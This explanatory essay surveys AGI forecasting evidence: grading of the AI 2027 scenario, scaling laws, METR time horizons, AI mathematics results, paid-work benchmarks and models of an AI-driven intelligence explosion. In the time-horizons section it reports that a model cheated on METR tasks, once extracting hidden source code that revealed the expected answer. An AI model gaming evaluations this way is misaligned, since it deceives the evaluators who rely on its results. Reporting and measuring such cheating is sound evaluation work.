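The most thorough attempt to grade an AGI forecast concerns AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how AI agents improve until, in early 2027, they can do all of a leading company's programming, and then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within about a year.

AI 2027 was a scenario and not quite a forecast. Lifland, one of its authors, says on the podcast episode AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. The team members all regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years for the takeoff, but not necessarily as more likely than not. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date close to the scenario's when the writing began and had moved it later by the time of publication, though many readers still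 took the title as a firm prediction.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate how fast events moved relative to each measurable prediction in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published, and the scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly a third of what the scenario predicted.

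Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the 85% the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category and concluded in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but they considered that a worse measure. They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

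The grade for AI 2027's time horizon forecast depends on whether the prediction is taken to be the published graph or the model behind it. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. The graph contained an error and showed a faster rise than the model did. The actual time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph.

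The scenario reached superintelligence around the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching it would take about 51 months, which moves the date to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then added as much as a year because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

In July 2026 they added a note that the pace now looked more like 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published the full regrading a month later in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with a range of roughly 70–90% depending on the metrics and averages used. Part of the rise may come from dropping some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been one of the clear misses. They were open about this and about other failures. The scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened,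 and their largest numerical error was again overestimating public concern.

This record is good evidence that the team understood the near-term trends. AI 2027 gave specific numbers in advance that many people thought absurd, and many of them turned out to be roughly right, though reached later than predicted. The record provides very little evidence about the intelligence explosion, in which AIs doing research compress years of progress into months, because that part of the scenario begins in 2027 and could not yet be graded. Describing progress as 75% of the scenario's pace also assumes that events are following the same course more slowly. The early milestones would look the same if progress stopped short of superintelligence.

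The project's methods also aren't independent lines of evidence. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave nearly the same answer. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, and all three feed the same larger model. The update says its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

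### Do the dates always move?

In October 2025, Heaven argued in MIT Technology Review that belief in AGI resembles a conspiracy theory, largely because no failure seems to count as evidence against it. In the article's main example, GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts that summer, but they pushed back their predicted dates for AGI rather than conclude that it was unattainable, or even that language models were the wrong route to it. Drawing on a researcher who studied a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal, Heaven compares the enthusiasts with that community. When some members died, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong.

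Heaven concedes that the analogy is imperfect and does not deny that the field has produced remarkable results. The charge also fits much of what people say about AGI. A senior executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away, because recruiting people from the trading firm Jane Street becomes hard if it is further off and there seems little point if it is closer. A date chosen for that reason fails nearly every test on the list, as does Altman's prediction of a system that he would be "willing to call" AGI.

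But forecasters should move their dates when the evidence changes. Somebody who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and then sees a disappointing model is right to go down to 45%. A forecaster who never lowered the number after bad news, or who quietly removed the old one, would be suspect. The AI Futures Project keeps its old numbers public and grades them, and its dates have moved both ways. Kokotajlo's moved later while the team was writing AI 2027, and the team's moved slightly earlier in August 2026. Its site lists the April update with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The institute's tournament and the survey that Epoch AI scored also produced dated forecasts that could be proved wrong, and some were. Heaven's charge is therefore fair against many believers in AGI, but wrong about AGI forecasting in general.

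Predictions of AGI itself are harder to test than predictions of next year's benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If the resulting models still fail on unfamiliar problems and long, multi-step tasks, that would weaken the view that more computing power will be enough. The August update allows a more exact test. Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI already made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI would double every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when the speedup reached around 20 times. Programmers should then be three times as fast by January 2027 and five times as fast by June. If they are still only twice as fast in June, an important part of his forecast was wrong.

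Nobody agrees on how to measure the speed-up. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put it at about four times, while a study by the evaluation group METR found between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. The August update also says that from now on its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and acknowledges that the authors had not made this clear before. The condition is reasonable, but it means a missed date could be blamed on a government that slowed development rather than on the forecast.

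Sceptics should also make forecasts that can be checked by a set date. "Language models will never lead to AGI" has no deadline, so its supporters can hold on to it however many surprises occur. Some doubters have given forecasts with a deadline. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts estimated 9%. One philosopher's judgment is an odd way to define AGI, but using it ensures that the question will have an answer.

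## What evidence supports expecting AGI within a few years?

The argument for AGI within a few years is mostly an extrapolation. It goes roughly as follows:

1. AI companies train each generation of models with more compute and better methods, and the models' prediction errors fall in a regular way.
2. Models that predict better are also more capable.
3. More capable models can finish longer tasks, and the length of task they can finish has grown exponentially for years.
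4. Success on test tasks carries over to work that people are paid for.
5. These trends continue for long enough to reach AGI.

No measurement can prove that a trend will continue, and the argument could fail even if it does. Prediction errors could keep falling without models gaining the abilities that a job requires, or models could pass every test and still do the work poorly.

### Scaling laws

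Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To measure how well a model predicts text, researchers give it a passage it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50% after reading the first three words, that token adds −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, to the sum. At 90%, it would add only about 0.11. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text because people don't write predictably enough.

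A scaling law relates the loss to the resources used in training. For compute, a common form is a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Researchers find A and α by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, measured an α of about 0.05 and left out E. With those values, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

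Developers can fit the curve on small, cheap models and then estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Sarma and colleagues, who are sceptical of most AGI forecasting methods, accept that scaling laws have some predictive value. However, the returns diminish steeply. Each further 11% cut in loss takes ten times as much compute as the last, so steady progress from compute alone requires exponential growth in spending.

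No known formula predicts general ability from the loss. The loss is an average over all tokens, and many tokens are easy to predict, such as the closing bracket in a line of code. A model could get much better at predicting the few tokens that determine whether a proof works while its average loss hardly changed.

The loss also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It omits reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model is rewarded for correct solutions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Judging progress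 over that period by loss alone would have missed most of it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this omission using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So perhaps half of recent progress would have happened with no improvement in loss, though Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

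The scaling law is therefore good evidence that more compute improves prediction, and better prediction has historically tended to come with more ability. Forecasting AGI from the loss curve also requires assuming that developers can afford to reach a level of loss low enough for AGI. Such a forecast would need to predict which capabilities appear at which loss, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted this.

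### The fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its own models, which AI companies rarely do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by loss and use it to set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

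*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models tested on the same unpublished text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster.

If loss follows a power law in compute and compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's drop in loss is smaller than the last, which is the opposite pattern. Something else must have changed at OpenAI, such as how fast it increased its compute or how well it used that compute.

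AI may have begun to speed up AI research, but LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks a more ordinary explanation should be considered first. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years until around March 2026, and Brockman described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used compute it already had. The timing fits, since the largest training runs take three or four months and the next big improvement came five or six months later.

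If gw is right, the steep fall should level off in 2027 as the backlog runs out, but if AI research is driving the fall, it should continue or get steeper. There have been too few models since February to tell yet which explanation is correct.

Some of the apparent acceleration could also come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the figures don't correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test text was small.

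Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break, and that matters more for forecasting when AGI will arrive. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that METR researchers suggested in December. Models differ in how much they gain from producing more output on a problem, and this could hide an improvement in how well the underlying model predicts text. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and until someone confirms it, the loss data are strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved but much weaker evidence that AGI moved closer at the same rate.

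OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

### How METR measures time horizons

Time horizons are easier to interpret than loss because they are based on tasks a person might do. METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

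METR measures a task's difficulty by paying skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. The professionals average about five years of relevant experience but have never seen the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

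An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve depends on the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. One way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is 70 minutes, β is about 0.6, and p is 90% for tasks of about 18 minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons near 99%, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

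An agent can succeed reliably at some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail reliably at others of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table's estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except those for Claude Opus 4.6, which come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

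| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

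GPT-5 is listed here at 3.6 hours because METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the older models. The change also shortened the horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The doubling time is 196 days over the whole period from 2019, and 89 days for models since 2024. All of these figures describe exponential growth, but the fastest rate is more than twice the slowest.

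The confidence intervals widen because METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. 虎嗅's figure of 12 hours for Astra in September is the same as METR's figure for Opus 4.6 seven months earlier, so 虎嗅 may have attributed the older model's result to Astra.

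Cheating is a further problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The title of METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

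### How far away is a one-month task?

If the horizon doubles every d months, the time until it reaches a target is:

t = d × log2(target / current)

Going from 12 hours to 96 takes three doublings (24, 48, 96). A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, was log2(167 / 12), or about 3.8, doublings away from a one-month task. That takes 27 months at seven months per doubling, or 15 months at four.

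The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's confidence interval, counting from February 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | December 2028 | October 2027 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | Spring 2028 | May 2027 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | November 2026 | July 2026 |

The dates span almost two and a half years, even though every row is based on the same model and the same kind of steady growth. The earliest dates have already passed, but METR's tasks aren't long enough to show whether the prediction came true.

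The required success rate matters even more than the doubling time. Starting from an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, a one-month task is about 7.2 doublings away, which takes 50 months at the slower rate and 29 at the faster one. An employer who needs work done properly 80% of the time could wait about two years longer than a researcher who is satisfied with 50%.

Forecasters who use this trend have recently been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that AI would reach tasks of 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks, and by March her guess had risen to more than 100 hours. A one-month task is less than one doubling beyond 100 hours. Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026) are more cautious, citing tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects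 by mid-2028.

Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for such long tasks. A month-long software project usually consists of smaller jobs that a team can share, whereas several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour jobs and coordinate with each other, they might manage projects of almost any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project requires somebody who understands all of it. If it does, the extrapolation predicts slower progress than will actually occur.

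There is strong evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, and extending the trend to month-long tasks is a modest extrapolation by the standards of technology forecasting. Sarma and colleagues would see AI completing software projects that last several weeks as a reason to reconsider long timelines. But the trend supports an AGI date only if AI makes similar progress in other work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points, and expects the length of tasks AI can complete to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In a field where that length is 100 times shorter than in software, AI needs 6.6 more doublings to reach its current level in software, which would take between two and four years at the same two rates.

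### Mathematics

AI has most clearly surpassed most people's abilities in mathematics. Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*) and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones.

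The open problems AI has solved in 2026 are better evidence of original thought than those problems, whose answers were already known. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight and not just hard work, and it is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the LEAP panel had thought AI unlikely to solve by 2027.

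The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly, including when they train language models. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^3 steps. Mathematicians had spent decades reducing the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the true limit to be 2. The proof puts the limit at exactly 2.25, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, n^3 is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, though the formula ignores constant factors that can make such methods impractical.

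A model that only repeated experts' views would have tried to prove that the limit was 2. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only recombine what people have written, unless "recombine" is broad enough to include what mathematicians do.

It is less clear how much these results reveal about other work. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up in three of four measures of AI progress, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth measure, a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Most jobs have no equivalent of a proof checker.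 The mathematical results show that current methods can produce original insight, but the argument for AGI soon assumes that they will also do so where feedback is slow or a matter of opinion.

### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests the link between benchmarks and jobs more directly. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. A typical project had taken a person a day or two. The AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

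In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

This is probably the best evidence for the fourth step of the argument, because the projects are real, many have nothing to do with programming, and human judges catch faults that an automatic test would miss. Such faults are common even in software. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

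The score is harder to extrapolate than a time horizon because it cannot exceed 100% and the remaining projects are those the best available model failed to complete. The test also leaves out much of what people do at work. Each project comes with a complete brief, so the agent never has to find out what a client wants or remember what the client disliked last time. Even a score of 100% would show only that AI can do freelance projects that somebody has already defined.

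In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) came closer to testing ordinary employment by giving those two models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee, although the two named models lead its index of AI capabilities and Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3% of the freelance projects. One small organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", and employees who know their organisation and are trusted to finish the job do much of that work. The trends in loss, task length and mathematics don't measure how quickly AI is acquiring those qualities, so anyone who uses those trends to predict AGI within a few years has to assume that AI will acquire the qualities in time.

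## Could AI speed up its own development?

Extrapolations of task length assume that AI will keep improving at roughly its recent pace, but the shortest AGI forecasts assume that progress will speed up because AI will do a growing share of AI research.

### From Good to Chan and colleagues

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave this argument its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

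That conclusion needs a further assumption, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the process could become very slow. Good also started from a machine already far beyond human ability, which leaves open whether a weaker one could start the process.

Chan and colleagues addressed both gaps in September 2026. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They are less certain than Good and say only that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. They concentrate on software, meaning training methods, data, code and the running of research, because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. The loop works like this:

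1. AI systems learn to do part of the research faster or better than people can.
2. The company runs many copies, so its effective research workforce grows.
3. The larger workforce finds software improvements sooner, which make the next AI systems more capable or cheaper to run.
4. The company puts those systems to work on research, and the workforce grows again.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for errors, while leading AI companies employ thousands of people. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's eight-hour day of work, then divide the first number by the second. The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than existing models, and that all of OpenAI's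 capacity would go to research, including the part that serves customers.

Older technologies also helped improve themselves. Better chips run better software for designing chips. But people still did much of the work in each round of improvement, so a better tool sped up only part of the process. As AI does more of the research, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger part of the process.

### The returns to research effort

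Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on whether the workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues express this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort, or r. They start with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, λ describes how much extra labour helps, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and r is λ divided by β.

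The table shows what this means if β is 1 and software quality first takes 4.5 months to double.

| r | First four doublings, in months | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4 | Ideas get harder faster than labour grows, and progress slows |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | The two effects cancel, and progress continues at the same rate |
| 1.4 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | Labour grows fast enough for progress to accelerate |

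Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill studied the history of three subfields of AI research, measuring the labour in each by the number of people who had published papers in it. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21). In two of the three subfields, the data are compatible with no explosion.

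Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For progress to become ten times faster, software quality has to double log2(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5, times. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on how fast training has recently become more efficient, and add up nine doublings to be safe:

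4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at the 2026 pace would take about five weeks.

The 17 months begin only when AI does all AI research, which had not happened by December 2026. The estimate also depends on r staying at its historical level, and on compute and data not running short, while software becomes about 360 times better. With β still at 1, the same method gives 31 months if r is 1.2 and 9 months if r is 1.9.

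The equation also stops making sense soon after the tenfold point. Doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down in this limit, and that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year. The calculation shows that a very large speed-up is compatible with the historical data, but the 17-month figure is too unreliable to plan around.

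### What could slow the loop

The variable r is meant to measure **diminishing returns**, which are common. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, it has taken more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress. The estimates of r for AI come from years when compute was also growing rapidly, and some improvements only help much when compute is plentiful. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If Ho and Whitfill credited software with gains that depended on more compute, r is lower than they estimate. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. Nobody knows which error is bigger, and the lowest central estimate, 1.2, is only slightly above 1, the threshold above which progress would accelerate.

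**Compute for experiments** may be the most serious obstacle. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas. According to the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. Compute is less of an obstacle if small experiments reliably predict what will work at large scale. Researchers can already use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss from smaller ones, but some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

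Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a formula for the trade-off, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same chips, a hundred times as much labour would make progress about 13 times faster, but only if labour can always make up for some of the missing compute. If each idea takes a fixed amount of compute to test, extra researchers eventually add nothing.

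**Tasks that are hard to automate** limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. A theoretical study by Davidson and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive progress despite such bottlenecks. There is little data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. But in some situations, AI already predicts better than experts which research ideas will work, a kind of judgement that many people would have expected to be among the last to be automated.

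**Training runs** can take months, however clever the researchers are. In the tenfold speed-up calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so the software would improve several times before a single run finished. Companies could work on an existing model instead of training a new one, or find ways to train faster. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how much either approach would help. Long runs seem more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent one.

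A shortage of training data could also slow the loop, although this is less of a problem in AI research than in most fields because a program can test many changes quickly.

### Writing most of the code

AI already does a large share of the work at the leading companies. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also estimates that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development by itself in August 2026, with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. This is more impressive than the code figure because it covers whole pieces of work.

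Google DeepMind's figures for code are similar. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the company's production code, though about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

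AI could write most of the code without speeding up research much. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that half to nothing. The researcher can then get at most twice as much done. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all share his conclusions, describes the same kind of limit when work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Progress would less than double, because experiments still need chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour with a fixed amount of compute multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5.

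In practice it may be smaller still. Somebody has to check what the AI wrote, and people ask for code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves, which raises AI's share without contributing much. A commenter on Kwa's analysis says faster coding lets their team test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. But the limit is temporary if AI moves on from coding to choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic's figure of 26% suggests this has begun.

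In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This may not contradict the October report, though it sounds like a reversal. The News International explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which could happen without much change in the overall pace. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing improvements made after the report's data ended. A measurement would settle the matter better than an interview, and the October report is the closest Google has come to publishing such a measurement.

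### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

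METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown at 1.9 times its former rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

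Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from every developer, the figure drops to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise no change in pace. The newer unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

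Readers can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Losing the bottleneck details is unfortunate because frictions are where the theory most lacks data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders have to take METR's word for it. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. It also admitted that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

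There is some reason to trust METR over Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

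The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

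### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

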